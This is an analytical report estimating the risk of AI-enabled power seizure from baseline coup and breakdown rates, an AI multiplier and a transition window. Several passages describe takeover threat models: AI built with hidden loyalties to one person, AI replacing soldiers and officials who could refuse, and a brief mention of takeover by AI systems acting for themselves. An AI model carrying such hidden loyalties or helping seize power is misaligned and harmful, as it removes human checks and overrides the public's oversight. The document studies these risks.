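# How window length and modelling choices change estimates of AI-enabled power seizure

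## The calculation and its inputs

An AI-enabled power seizure is an event in which one person or a small group uses advanced artificial intelligence to gain lasting control of a state outside its constitutional rules. No such event has happened yet, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases. Some estimates instead start from the rate at which coups and democratic breakdowns occurred without AI, increase that rate by a factor to account for AI's effects, and apply the result to a transition lasting a few years. The calculation is simple, but every input is uncertain, and a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which values were used.

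AI could change the rate because it could replace the helpers that plotters and rulers have always needed. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep the state running, and either group can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check, because a leader could replace these people with systems loyal to him alone. Developers could also build hidden loyalties into systems that armies and ministries later adopt, or a few people could keep the strongest capabilities in cyber offence and strategic planning to themselves. The loyal force does not need to be large. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds once soldiers expect it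 to succeed. A tenth of the armed forces can then prevail if the rest stand aside. All of these scenarios require AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and most also require governments and armies to give such systems important work.

### What counts as a power seizure

The event to estimate is a *power seizure*, in which a small group or one person gains lasting control of a state outside its constitutional rules, either by a coup or by dismantling checks from within office. Davidson likewise distinguishes a military coup from what political scientists call an executive coup, in which a head of state packs the courts and legislature until nothing constrains the office.

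A coup counts as a power seizure here only if it is "lasting". This excludes a coup in Ghana that Davidson mentions, after which discontent was so widespread that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government.

Timing causes more trouble, because an executive coup may not have a clear date as a military coup does. Venezuela, Davidson's main example of an executive coup, went from a fairly healthy democracy in the 1970s to an authoritarian state by 2020, and observers could reasonably disagree about the year in which it stopped being a democracy. A calculation over a four-year window has to count the event as inside or outside, and a ruler who starts dismantling checks in year three and finishes in year seven falls outside.

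The definition also excludes some outcomes that people fear just as much. One is a takeover by AI systems acting for themselves. Another is a scenario that Hadshar described on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, in which the United States still holds elections, but AI systems run by large technology companies shape the choice of candidates and a handful of oligarchs make the important decisions. A few people would then hold most of the power, perhaps without anyone breaking a constitutional rule.

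### From a yearly rate to a probability

The calculation uses a *hazard*, the rate at which an event occurs per year, given that it has not yet occurred. If the hazard stays at 0.07% a year, the average wait is about 1,400 years. At values this small, the hazard nearly equals the probability of the event within one year. The difference grows as the hazard rises, because the hazard can exceed 100% a year while the probability cannot.

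Adding up the hazard over a period gives the *cumulative hazard*, written H. For a constant hazard it is simply the hazard times the number of years; for a changing one it is the area under the curve. To get from H to a probability, divide the period into n short slices. The chance of an event in any one slice is about H/n, so the chance of passing through all of them without an event is (1 − H/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get shorter, that product approaches exp(−H). The probability of at least one event is what remains:

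P = 1 − exp(−H)

Three inputs make up H in the simplest model of an AI transition. The *baseline rate* is the yearly hazard of power seizure expected without advanced AI. The *multiplier* is the factor by which AI is assumed to raise the baseline rate. The *transition window* is the period in which AI makes a power seizure unusually feasible and safeguards have not yet caught up. Together they give:

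P = 1 − exp(−baseline × multiplier × window)

When H is small, P is very nearly equal to H. The next term in the expansion is H²/2, so at H = 0.028, using H in place of P overstates the probability by only 0.04 percentage points. In this range the model is close to plain multiplication, so doubling any one input roughly doubles the probability. Doubling the baseline and halving the multiplier gives exactly the same result, so two people can agree on the final probability while disagreeing about the inputs.

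The curve flattens as H grows.

| Cumulative hazard H | Probability P | P after doubling H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.028 | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 86.5% | 98.2% |

The flattening occurs because, once a seizure has probably happened, most of the extra hazard applies to cases where it can no longer make a difference. This is also why the multiplier is applied to the hazard rather than the probability. If a country has a 15% chance of a power seizure over four years, multiplying that probability by ten would give 150%, which is meaningless. Multiplying the hazard by ten gives about 80%.

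### The reference case

The *reference case* is a worked example for one state that helps show what each choice does. Its numbers are illustrative assumptions, not a forecast.

| Input | Reference value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate | 0.07% a year | 0.01–0.5% a year |
| Multiplier | 10 | 2–50 |
| Transition window | 4 years | 2–8 years |

The cumulative hazard is 0.0007 × 10 × 4 = 0.028, and P = 1 − exp(−0.028), or 2.8%. Without AI, the probability over the same four years would be 0.28%. The 2.8% includes power seizures that would have happened without AI, so AI adds about 2.5 percentage points.

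The ranges are also assumptions, not confidence intervals estimated from data. The probability is 0.04% with all three inputs at their low ends and 86% with all three at their high ends, where H reaches 2. Few people would defend either combination, but the gap shows that the formula alone does little to narrow the estimate.

Each input involves further choices. A baseline rate depends on a *reference class*, the set of past countries and years used to count seizures, and a *prior*, the probability distribution assigned to the unknown rate before seeing the data. The prior matters a lot when the count is close to zero, as it is for long-established democracies. The model also needs a *break*, an assumed departure of the hazard from its historical level. The modeller must choose when the break starts, how the hazard rises and whether the break ends. The reference case uses a crude break, in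 which the full multiplier applies from the first day of the window and stops on the last.

Analysts have standard tools for measuring how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result. A *tornado diagram* is a bar chart that shows how much the result changes when each input in turn moves from its low to its high value, with the longest bar at the top. *Monte Carlo simulation* repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their distributions, which gives a distribution of results. An input's *variance share* is the fraction of the variance in those results that is due to that input.

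The 2.8% covers only one established democracy during the window, and it is conditional on the transition happening. If the annual baseline of 0.07% also applied to the other 26 years of a thirty-year period, the total would be about 4.5%. Ten states with the same inputs and independent risks would have a 24% chance of at least one seizure among them. Davidson told AXRP that already autocratic countries such as China and Russia seem to him at very large risk of an executive coup, so a figure for an established democracy is a poor guide to the risk worldwide. Someone who doubts that sufficiently powerful AI will arrive would need to scale down the AI part of the result accordingly.

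### Published figures

Few people have publicly estimated this risk, and Tom Davidson's estimate is the one readers are most likely to encounter. He gave it in July 2025 in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), whose full transcript accompanies The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Asked about the risk of an AI-enabled coup over the next thirty years, he guessed "10% or something" for the United States. Ignoring AI, he would have said a few per cent, maybe around 2%, based on existing political trends.

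A 2% risk spread evenly over thirty years corresponds to a hazard of 0.067% a year, close to the baseline in the reference case. The two are therefore easy to compare, but the match doesn't independently support the baseline, because Davidson's 2% is itself a guess. A guess of 3% would have given 0.10% a year. It is also unclear whether his 10% includes the 2%. The question was about AI-enabled coups, so on a literal reading the ordinary risk is additional, and the total is near 12%. Modelling the risk requires choosing one of these readings.

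The host, Gus Docker, then asked about five years, which is about as long as the reference case's window. Davidson, the best-known estimator, called that "really tough" and gave no probability. He said he would see no risk on that timescale if not for the prospect of AI automating AI research. He then described a sequence he could not rule out: automated research after three years, superintelligent AI controlled by a few people after four, and a power seizure by one route or another after five.

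He thinks the risk will probably emerge and then be decided "within a four year period", though he did not say when the four years would begin. He was discussing elections and worried that the matter could be settled between one vote and the next. He also expected the danger to pass, because he thinks a society could be much safer from coups than today's democracies are once AI systems throughout the economy, the government and the military are built to maintain a balance of power. The idea of a transition window, a limited period of raised hazard, is based on this view.

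A month later, on AXRP, Davidson again said 10% for the United States, this time without a time limit. He added that the number was "very made up" and roughly the same as his probability of a takeover by AI itself. Thinking aloud, he wondered whether it should be higher, since a company or a head of state could each seize power. The two interviews should count as one piece of evidence because they record the same person's judgement within weeks.

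80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers addressing large global problems, gives the issue its highest priority rating in its problem profile, *Extreme power concentration*. The profile judges the probability "high enough to be very concerning" but offers no overall figure, and it acknowledges high uncertainty about the problem's scope. Its subject is also broader than a power seizure. 80,000 Hours is concerned with a world in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future, and it notes that the path from a successful power grab over one institution to that outcome might be long. No numerical estimate from 2026 for the narrower event seems to have replaced Davidson's.

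### Reading a single percentage

Davidson's 10% estimate specifies a country and a time limit, but not how the risk is distributed over the thirty years. If the risk is spread evenly, any four-year period carries a probability of 1.4%. If everything above the 2% baseline instead falls within a single four-year period, which is closer to what Davidson expects, that period carries about 8.4%. This is six times as much, and it raises the implied multiplier over the baseline from about five to more than thirty. Both distributions add up to 10% over thirty years, but someone deciding how urgently to put safeguards in place would want to know which one Davidson meant.

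The 10% figure also depends on how likely it is that AI strong enough to matter arrives within the thirty years. If that chance were 50%, and the risk without such AI were 2%, an overall 10% would imply a risk of about 18% if it did arrive. Davidson's reasons also reflected conditions in July 2025. He cited fast progress in AI, a lack of interest in regulating the companies, and an American executive that he considered poorly constrained. A reader who thinks any of these has changed since then has grounds to revise the estimate without disputing his reasoning.

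The choice of event matters at least as much. The forum post *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US* collects forecasts about American democracy as they stood on 8 October 2025. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform, the probability that the United States would not be a democracy by 2030 was 25%, while the probability that Donald Trump would be in power beyond 2028 was 3%. On Manifold, a prediction market, a question on whether Trump's second term would be the end of democracy "as we know it" stood at 48%. The post warns that many of these questions have less than ideal criteria for deciding the answer. If the 25% were treated as a forecast of power seizure, it would imply a hazard of nearly 7% a year, about a hundred times the baseline in the reference case, without any special allowance for AI. Some of that gap may be real disagreement about the state of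 American institutions. But a country can lose its standing as a democracy on some index without anyone gaining lasting control of it, and the percentages alone don't show how much of the gap comes from that difference.

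## The baseline rate and the prior

An analyst estimates the baseline rate by dividing the number of past events by the number of years in which they could have happened, and must first decide which events and years to count. The reference case uses 0.07% a year. Published data on coups and democratic breakdowns can yield anything from less than one in a million to nearly 8% a year, and little of that spread comes from disagreement about what happened in each country.

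### Coups, breakdowns and the countries to count

Coup attempts give the highest rate. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois keeps a dataset of organised efforts to remove a national executive suddenly and irregularly, or to displace the leaders of another branch of government. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) arranged these data by country and year in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, covering about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. Of 10,764 country-years, 839 contained a coup attempt, or about 8%, and 376 contained a successful one, or 3.5%. Requiring success therefore cuts the rate by more than half.

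Neither figure describes an established democracy. In years with a successful coup, the typical country had an income of about $3,100 a head and a regime less than six years old. In years without a coup attempt, it had an income of about $5,400 a head and a regime about seventeen years old. Baker and colleagues also fitted an equation in which the probability of an attempt falls with income, growth, democracy and the age of the regime. Their coefficients imply that a full democracy in 2020 with average growth and an income of $60,000 a head has about a 0.5% chance of an attempt each year if its regime is 50 years old, and about 0.02% if it is 200 years old. The average regime in the data is 16 years old, so the 0.02% estimate extrapolates far beyond most of the observations. Nearly every estimate for the United States has this problem.

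Counting only coups also misses the seizures that leaders carry out from within office. In *Is democracy in danger?*, a draft of his 2023 article, Treisman (2021) sorted 195 breakdowns of democracy by how they happened, using data from Polity and Freedom House. Polity scores countries from −10 to +10 back to the early 1800s and counts 6 or more as a democracy. Freedom House has rated countries as free, partly free or not free since 1972. On Polity's definition, coups ended 44% of the failed democracies and incumbents ended 49%. On Freedom House's, coups ended 23% and incumbents ended 76%. Coups have become much rarer over time, so incumbents now end more democracies than coups do. A baseline for power seizure has to include both routes, but it should exclude the foreign invasions that make up most of the remainder, such as Germany's invasion of Norway in 1940.

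Breakdown is fairly common among democracies of all kinds. Between 2000 and 2018, Treisman counted 22 breakdowns using Polity's definition and 40 using the definition from V-Dem, a research project that bases its ratings on surveys of country experts. If the world had about 95 democracies in a typical year, those counts correspond to breakdown rates of 1.2% and 2.2% a year. The rates differ only because the two projects use different thresholds for counting a breakdown.

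An analyst interested in the United States will want a narrower reference class, but it is not obvious how narrow it should be. A blog post by Applied Divinity Studies (2020) shows how much the choice matters. It estimates the chance of American regime collapse over four years at 1.7% from the one presidential election in 58 that led to secession, 3% from the rate at which new states have appeared since 2000, and 16% from the share of countries with a civil war. Another of its rates varies between 1.1% and 4.1% depending on the year from which it counts independence referendums. The 16% counts wars already under way rather than wars that begin, so it is not a hazard. A commenter objected that such rates treat every country as equally likely to break up. The author had partly anticipated this and checked how fragile countries had looked before their civil wars started. All of them had scored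 far worse than the United States, and the author concluded that the base rate for countries like it "is actually 0%". The post's final guess was about 3% per four years, or 0.76% a year, for an event that includes secession and civil war as well as power seizure.

A democracy's wealth and age are more principled ways to narrow the reference class, because both predict survival across many datasets. Treisman found that, excluding foreign occupations, no democracy had failed with an income above about $26,000 a head or after more than 52 years. In Polity's data, 73% of failures occurred in countries that had been democratic for less than twenty years and had incomes below $10,000 a head.

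These limits are weaker evidence than they sound, because any dataset has a richest failure, and the failure rate above that income is zero by construction. The limits also change over time. Treisman lists the richest failure under each of five definitions (Malaysia, Hungary twice, Poland and Turkey), and all five date from 2014 to 2018, so the limits would have been lower in 2013.

### Treisman's estimates for the United States

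Treisman's main estimates avoid a sharp cut-off. He kept all democracies in the data and fitted a curve to show how the hazard varies with their characteristics. His model is a *Weibull survival model*, in which the hazard for a democracy that has lasted t years is

h(t) = p × t^(p−1) × exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The parameter p determines whether the hazard rises or falls as a democracy ages, and each x is a characteristic of the country. Treisman used characteristics including income, growth, past years of democracy, earlier breakdowns, presidential government, the previous year's democracy score and the state of neighbouring countries. Each coefficient multiplies the hazard. In the Polity data, which cover 3,656 country-years, doubling a country's income lowers the hazard by about a third.

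He then entered the latest American values. The estimated yearly hazard was 0.04% for falling below Polity's threshold, 0.07% for ceasing to be a democracy on V-Dem's definition and 0.6% for losing Freedom House's "free" status. With a fourth dataset, the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, it was 0.00002%. The published article, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman, 2023), likewise concludes that the historical data make an American breakdown extremely improbable.

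The V-Dem estimate is the same as the baseline in the reference case and, unlike Davidson's 2% over thirty years, comes from data. It still needs care, because Treisman tested how well his models ranked countries by their risk of failing next. They did well. His twenty riskiest electoral democracies included four of the seven that failed in 2019–20, compared with three for a machine-learning model trained on about 450 variables. But a model can rank countries well and still be wrong by a large factor about the hazard of the safest ones, because none of those have failed and there is nothing to check the number against.

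The lowest estimates appear imprecise. A simpler V-Dem model, using only income and state capacity, predicted 19 breakdowns for 2000–2018, when 40 occurred, although adding measures of growth and fragility raised the prediction to 46. In the full Polity model, Germany in 1932 was 115 times as likely to fail as the United States in 2018; when Treisman dropped the variables that were not statistically significant, the ratio fell to 62. The Lexical Index result looks least reliable, because its multiplier for each unit of log years of past democracy is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, while the other four models put it between 0.04 and 0.64. With so extreme a coefficient, the model will give almost any old democracy a breakdown risk near zero.

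Treisman warns that his numbers are only ball-park figures. They support his comparison between countries better than they support precise estimates. On the Polity data, the lowest estimated hazard at which a democracy has failed was 0.21%, for Greece in 1949. That is about five times the American figure and well inside the range used in the reference case.

### One in 1.8 million

Adam Przeworski, a political scientist who has studied the survival of democracies for decades, has published a far smaller number. Before the 2020 election, he put the probability that the loser would not respect the result at 1 in 1.8 million elections, based on the 22 times that power had passed between parties in the United States. That November, Przeworski (2020) gave 1 in 1.6 million elections in *The American Exceptionalism*. Przeworski (2025) returned to 1 in 1.8 million, but per country-year rather than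 per election, and based on income as well as 23 such transfers of power. Presidential elections come every four years, so 1 in 1.8 million elections would be about 1 in 7 million years. With the larger, per-year figure, a multiplier of 10 and a four-year window give a probability of 1 in 45,000.

The reasoning behind the number is plausible. LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014) argues that an incumbent may refuse to leave because he fears what his opponents will do to him. Once one government has left peacefully, the winners know that the losers gave up power, and both sides have less to fear next time. The first alternation should therefore be rare and difficult, and later ones much easier. But the article also notes that a party that yielded once might not do so again, because people and circumstances change.

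The mechanism cannot supply a probability as small as one in 1.8 million. In the 2020 blog post *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, Skeptonomics asks how anyone could measure such a probability from about a hundred democracies. Przeworski did not explain the calculation, and Skeptonomics infers from his earlier work that he used a logistic regression. In that kind of model, each further alternation divides the odds of breakdown by the same factor, however few countries have reached that many alternations.

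The result is sensitive to how much each alternation reduces the odds of breakdown. Suppose a country with no alternations has a 10% chance of breakdown at an election. For that chance to fall to 1 in 1.8 million after 22 alternations, each alternation must divide the odds by about 1.74. If the true factor is 1.4, the chance is about 1 in 15,000, which is 120 times as high. Data from young democracies with a handful of alternations could easily fail to distinguish the two factors, because after three alternations the odds differ only by a factor of about two.

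This is why a point estimate from the fitted curve misleads. The true factor could be higher or lower than the estimate, but an error in one direction changes the probability much more than an error in the other. If the two factors in the example are equally likely, the probability of breakdown is the average of the two answers, about 1 in 30,000, and nearly all of it comes from the higher one. Skeptonomics makes the same point about Przeworski, who reports only the single most likely value and leaves out uncertainty that points overwhelmingly towards higher probabilities.

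The post's second objection is that the data are clustered. Przeworski's method appears to treat each year of each democracy as separate evidence, but a president usually stays in office for four years or more, and a recession or a regional wave of unrest affects many countries at once. A thousand country-years may therefore contain only as much information as a few hundred independent ones.

For its own estimate, Skeptonomics took a dataset of democracies published in 2010 and kept only the years after each democracy turned fifty. This left 25 countries and 1,076 country-years, with no breakdowns. If every year is independent, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly probability runs from zero to 0.34%, and a standard correction for unseen events gives 0.1%. At the other extreme, estimating each age separately leaves at most 25 observations per age and gives 3.7%. The author rejects both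 extremes and settles on 0.2–1% a year.

The author acknowledges that this range is a judgement. It corresponds to between 100 and 500 independent observations. The author also describes it as about 10,000 times Przeworski's probability, but that compares a rate per year with a rate per election. The gap would be larger if both rates were per election. The criticism of Przeworski holds without this range, because an analyst can accept that old democracies are very safe and still deny that anyone has enough data to tell a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million.

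Przeworski seems to have reached a similar view of what his figure can show. In the same 2025 text, he calls the probability "zero", but then writes that neither his analytical nor his statistical results equip him to understand the events unfolding in the United States.

### When the count is zero

An analyst who prefers to avoid extrapolated curves can count events instead, but the safest class has none. The *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the rate that makes the data most probable, is the number of events divided by the number of years. With no events it is 0%, and multiplying it by any factor still gives 0%. Nobody believes the true rate is exactly zero, so the analyst needs a prior.

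The usual choice for a yearly probability is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. After k events in n years, the average of the updated distribution is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

In effect, a is the number of events the analyst adds to the count before looking at the data. A *uniform prior*, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, has a = b = 1. The *Jeffreys prior* has a = b = ½ and puts more weight near 0 and 1. The statistician Harold Jeffreys derived it by requiring that the answer not depend on the scale used to express the unknown quantity. With zero events in 1,000 country-years, the estimate is 0.05% a year under the Jeffreys prior and 0.1% under the uniform prior.

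An upper bound on the yearly rate needs no prior. At a yearly rate r, the chance of seeing no events in n years is about exp(−nr). Setting this to 5% gives nr ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on r is 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 1,000 years, the bound is 0.3%. Skeptonomics obtained a higher bound of 0.34%, mainly because its interval leaves 2.5% in the upper tail instead of 5%.

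The table applies these formulas to an illustrative 1,000 country-years, to the 1,076 years in the critic's data and to the American record alone. According to Treisman, the United States had been a democracy for 218 years by 2018 on Polity's coding and for 98 on V-Dem's, which starts the count after women gained the vote. The figures in brackets are the four-year probabilities with a multiplier of 10.

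| Country-years without a breakdown | Jeffreys mean | Uniform mean | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (illustrative) | 0.05% (2.0%) | 0.10% (3.9%) | 0.30% (11%) |
| 1,076 (democracies over fifty) | 0.046% (1.8%) | 0.093% (3.6%) | 0.28% (11%) |
| 218 (United States, Polity) | 0.23% (8.7%) | 0.45% (17%) | 1.4% (42%) |
| 98 (United States, V-Dem) | 0.51% (18%) | 1.0% (33%) | 3.1% (71%) |

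Both priors are defensible, but with no events the uniform prior gives twice the rate of the Jeffreys prior in every row, because the numerator comes entirely from the prior. This influence shrinks quickly once events occur. With ten breakdowns in 1,000 years, the Jeffreys mean would be 1.05% and the uniform mean 1.10%. The size of the reference class also matters. An analyst who uses only the American record since 1921 gets a rate eleven times that of one who pools all democracies more than fifty years old, even though neither record contains a failure.

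Neither prior in the table uses what is known about democracies in general. An analyst could instead start from an average breakdown rate of 2% a year, roughly the rate for all democracies this century on V-Dem's count. With a = 1, the 1,076 clean years reduce that estimate to 0.09%; with a = 0.1 and the same starting average, they reduce it to 0.009%. The smaller value of a places much of the prior's weight on rates very close to zero, which suits someone who thinks that wealth and age make some democracies almost immune. Under that prior, a clean record is strong evidence that these democracies are the immune ones. Much of the dispute over Przeworski's number is about how much belief in near-immunity is reasonable before looking at the old democracies. That question cannot be settled from their record, which fits a rate of 0.009% about as well as 0.09%.

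The count of zero breakdowns depends on how the data are coded. Using Polity's data, Treisman records a breakdown in Greece in 1915 after 52 years of democracy, and the Lexical Index has one in Venezuela in 2008 after 51 years. Adding one such case to the 1,076 years would triple the Jeffreys mean to 0.14% and double the uniform mean to 0.19%.

### Whether the United States still belongs in the safest class

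All of these estimates rely on American data from before 2025, or on countries that the United States used to resemble. V-Dem lowered the United States' score on its Liberal Democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. Among more than 25,000 country-years since 1789, only 36 had a larger one-year fall. Two other organisations that rate democracies also recorded notable American declines in 2025, and V-Dem's measures of legislative and judicial constraints on the executive reached their lowest levels in over a century (Pew Research Center, 2026). Weak constraints on the executive are closely related to power seizure by people already in office.

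V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) removed the United States from its list of liberal democracies for the first time in over fifty years. Treisman also tracked failures of liberal democracy on V-Dem's coding, and up to 2020 none had occurred above an income of $25,000 or after more than 44 years. He put American income at $55,000 and the country's tenure as a liberal democracy at 50 years, so by this less severe measure of failure, the United States has now failed well beyond the limits that had seemed protective. This is not a power seizure, or even a breakdown in the sense of Treisman's 0.07%, which concerned the loss of democracy altogether.

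Polity rates the United States more harshly, but its rating is less trustworthy. According to Forking Paths' *Is American democracy doomed?*, Polity reclassified the country as a non-democracy in early 2025. It had already done so for 2020, but Treisman excluded that decision from his data because it contradicted Polity's earlier practice. Accepting either coding adds an event to a reference class that was supposed to have none.

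Political scientists take a view between these. Bright Line Watch, which surveys them regularly, asks them to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. Their average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025. *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (Bright Line Watch, 2025) reports an average of 54 in September 2025, closer to the 44 that the same experts gave an invented illiberal democracy than to the 92 they gave an invented strong one. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (Bright Line Watch, 2026) reports a recovery to 60 by July 2026, level with Mexico and far below Britain (83) and Canada (88), which an analyst would normally place in the same reference class as the United States. Bright Line Watch (2026) again refers to a partial rebound when describing its October 2026 survey.

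The July survey also contains something close to a forecast of power seizure. It asked the 568 experts which of four systems would best describe the United States in 2032, and they gave an average probability of 8% to one in which leaders cannot be voted out and face no functional checks. Spread over six years, this is a hazard of about 1.4% a year, twenty times the reference baseline. The figure may be too high. Bright Line Watch corrects its experts' forecasts of specific events because past ones were too pessimistic, and people who have to divide 100% among four options may give too much to the least likely one. Some respondents may also have had AI in mind, in which case multiplying their figure by an AI factor would count the same risk twice.

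Comparative politics researchers reply that wealth and age still protect the United States. In *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, Kaufman (2025) distinguishes erosion, which he thinks is severe and likely to continue, from the loss of minimally fair elections. Income per person was $89,678 in the United States, compared with $25,703 in Hungary, the richest backsliding country to become authoritarian. Rich societies also tend to have large middle classes and diverse private sectors, and contenders for power have more to lose from an all-or-nothing fight. Kaufman adds that the states run elections, that lower courts have ruled against the administration, and that the United States scores 0.98 on an index of civil society participation, compared with Hungary's 0.44. He concedes that the causal link between wealth and democracy remains unclear and may not hold in future.

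Treisman's model can combine the two sides because it includes the previous year's democracy score alongside wealth and age. V-Dem lowered the American score on its Electoral Democracy index, which the model uses, from 0.84 to 0.74. With Treisman's coefficient, a fall of 0.10 multiplies the hazard by about 3.6. That would raise the annual hazard from 0.07% to about 0.26%, with the protection from wealth and age still in place. V-Dem's uncertainty interval for the 2025 score, 0.69 to 0.79, gives annual hazards between 0.13% and 0.49%. The calculation is rough, since V-Dem revises its scores with each release. The index may also understate the change, because V-Dem updates its election indicators only in election years, so the 2025 score still reflects the 2024 vote. Even so, the calculation suggests that the United States can keep most of its historical protection and still have a baseline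 rate several times the one in the reference case.

### The sources' rates and the reference range

The next table sets the main rates beside the reference range of 0.01–0.5%. The last column applies the reference multiplier and window to each.

| Source of the rate | Yearly rate | Four-year probability with multiplier 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Treisman, Lexical Index | 0.00002% | 0.0008% |
| Przeworski, per country-year | 0.00006% | 0.002% |
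| Treisman, Polity | 0.04% | 1.6% |
| Democracies over fifty, Jeffreys prior | 0.046% | 1.8% |
| Treisman, V-Dem | 0.07% | 2.8% |
| Democracies over fifty, uniform prior | 0.093% | 3.6% |
| Treisman, V-Dem, with the 2025 score | 0.26% | 9.7% |
| Skeptonomics | 0.2–1% | 7.7–33% |
| Treisman, Freedom House | 0.6% | 21% |
| Bright Line Watch, experts' average for 2032 | 1.4% | 43% |
| Successful coups, all countries | 3.5% | 75% |
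| Coup attempts, all countries | 7.8% | 96% |

The range leaves out both ends of the table. The two coup rates describe mostly poor countries with young regimes, and the two smallest rates come from extrapolating curves far beyond any observed failure, so neither pair gives a credible rate for an established democracy. The low end of the range, 0.01%, already allows for a strong prior belief that such a democracy is nearly immune.

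The upper limit of 0.5% is harder to defend for the United States. An analyst can set aside Freedom House's 0.6% because a country can lose "free" status without anyone seizing power, but cannot so easily dismiss the experts' 1.4% or the top of the critic's range. An analyst who used 1% would not be ignoring the evidence. For a long-established democracy with stable ratings, 0.07% remains a reasonable central value. For the United States at the end of 2026, something near 0.25% fits the evidence better. That would raise the reference result from 2.8% to nearly 10% with the same assumptions about AI.

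## The length of the transition window

The reference case assumes a window of four years, with a range of two to eight. The baseline rate had a historical record to draw on, but the window's length does not. An analyst has to decide which event opens the window and which closes it, then forecast both dates.

### What opens and closes the window

Davidson's argument about soldiers and officials suggests that the window opens only when AI can replace them entirely. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, he described "a bit of a phase shift" at that point, because until then AI only makes these people more productive and a leader still depends on them. He expects competition between countries to bring automated armies surprisingly soon. But armed forces have to build and buy the robots, so the window probably opens some time after AI can do most desk work.

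Automated AI research would probably come earlier. Davidson thinks it is the most important development to watch, because going from about a thousand top researchers to millions of automated ones could speed up progress on every capability useful to a plotter. It would also let the head of an AI company build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems with few employees able to notice. That loyalty becomes dangerous only after an army or a government deploys the systems. A window that opens with automated research therefore includes years when someone could prepare a power seizure but not yet carry it out, and applying the full multiplier to those years overstates the risk.

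The window closes when safeguards are in place. Davidson's examples include AI systems that follow the law rather than one person's orders and that report suspicious activity to several powerful people. He hopes such systems will be in place before progress becomes very fast, in which case the window might barely open. Forecasters mostly estimate when AI will reach superintelligence, which is a poor closing date for the window because superintelligence could make its owner stronger while safeguards are still missing.

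The choice of markers can matter more than the forecasts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI research becomes automated in 2029, superintelligence arrives in 2031, armies can replace most soldiers in 2032 and adequate safeguards are in place in 2035. With the other reference inputs unchanged, analysts who agree on all four dates could still get any of these results:

| Window opens | Window closes | Length | Probability |
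|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Superintelligence | 2 years | 1.4% |
| Automated armies | Safeguards in place | 3 years | 2.1% |
| Automated AI research | Safeguards in place | 6 years | 4.1% |

Faster AI progress doesn't necessarily shorten the window either, because the opening date depends mostly on technology, while the closing date depends partly on legislatures and government procurement. If automated research arrived in 2027 instead and safeguards still took until 2035, the last window in the table would grow to eight years and its probability would rise to 5.4%.

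### Forecasts of the time between milestones

The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *AI Futures Model*, released at the end of December 2025, simulates how AI might speed up its own development. The model's first milestone is an *automated coder*, which can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. The second is a *superhuman AI researcher*, which makes that project's human researchers obsolete as well. The last is *superintelligence*, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the margin between the best humans and the median professional.

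How long this takes depends heavily on what the project calls research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI does all the coding, a shortage of computing power for experiments limits progress, and further improvements in coding help less and less. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but new ideas become harder to find. The balance between these effects determines whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the one before.

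Let b be the ratio between the lengths of successive doublings. If the first doubling takes one year, n doublings take

1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b) years

Ten doublings take 3.2 years with b = 0.7 and 26 years with b = 1.2. The project's median estimate is 1.2, but b is below 1 in 38% of its simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. These values apply if only research taste improves. The full model also includes growing computing power and better coding, so its transitions are faster than the formula alone implies.

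Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, used it to estimate a 26% chance of moving from an automated coder to superintelligence in under one year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his overall forecast, mainly because the model omits the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. The increase from 43% to 60% is large and rests on judgement. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo trusted the model less on the speed of this transition than on its start date, and he expected little new evidence about the speed to emerge during 2026.

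The project's later updates changed the starting date of the window more than its length. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also became about a year and a half earlier. Because both milestones moved by similar amounts, the update gives little reason to shorten the window.

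In August 2026, the AI Futures Project adjusted its forecasts to account for a developer having to train a new model before it can benefit from better software. This made the forecast transition somewhat slower and very fast transitions less likely. The project also clarified that its forecasts assume development at the fastest technically feasible pace, so government intervention could make the real transition longer than forecast.

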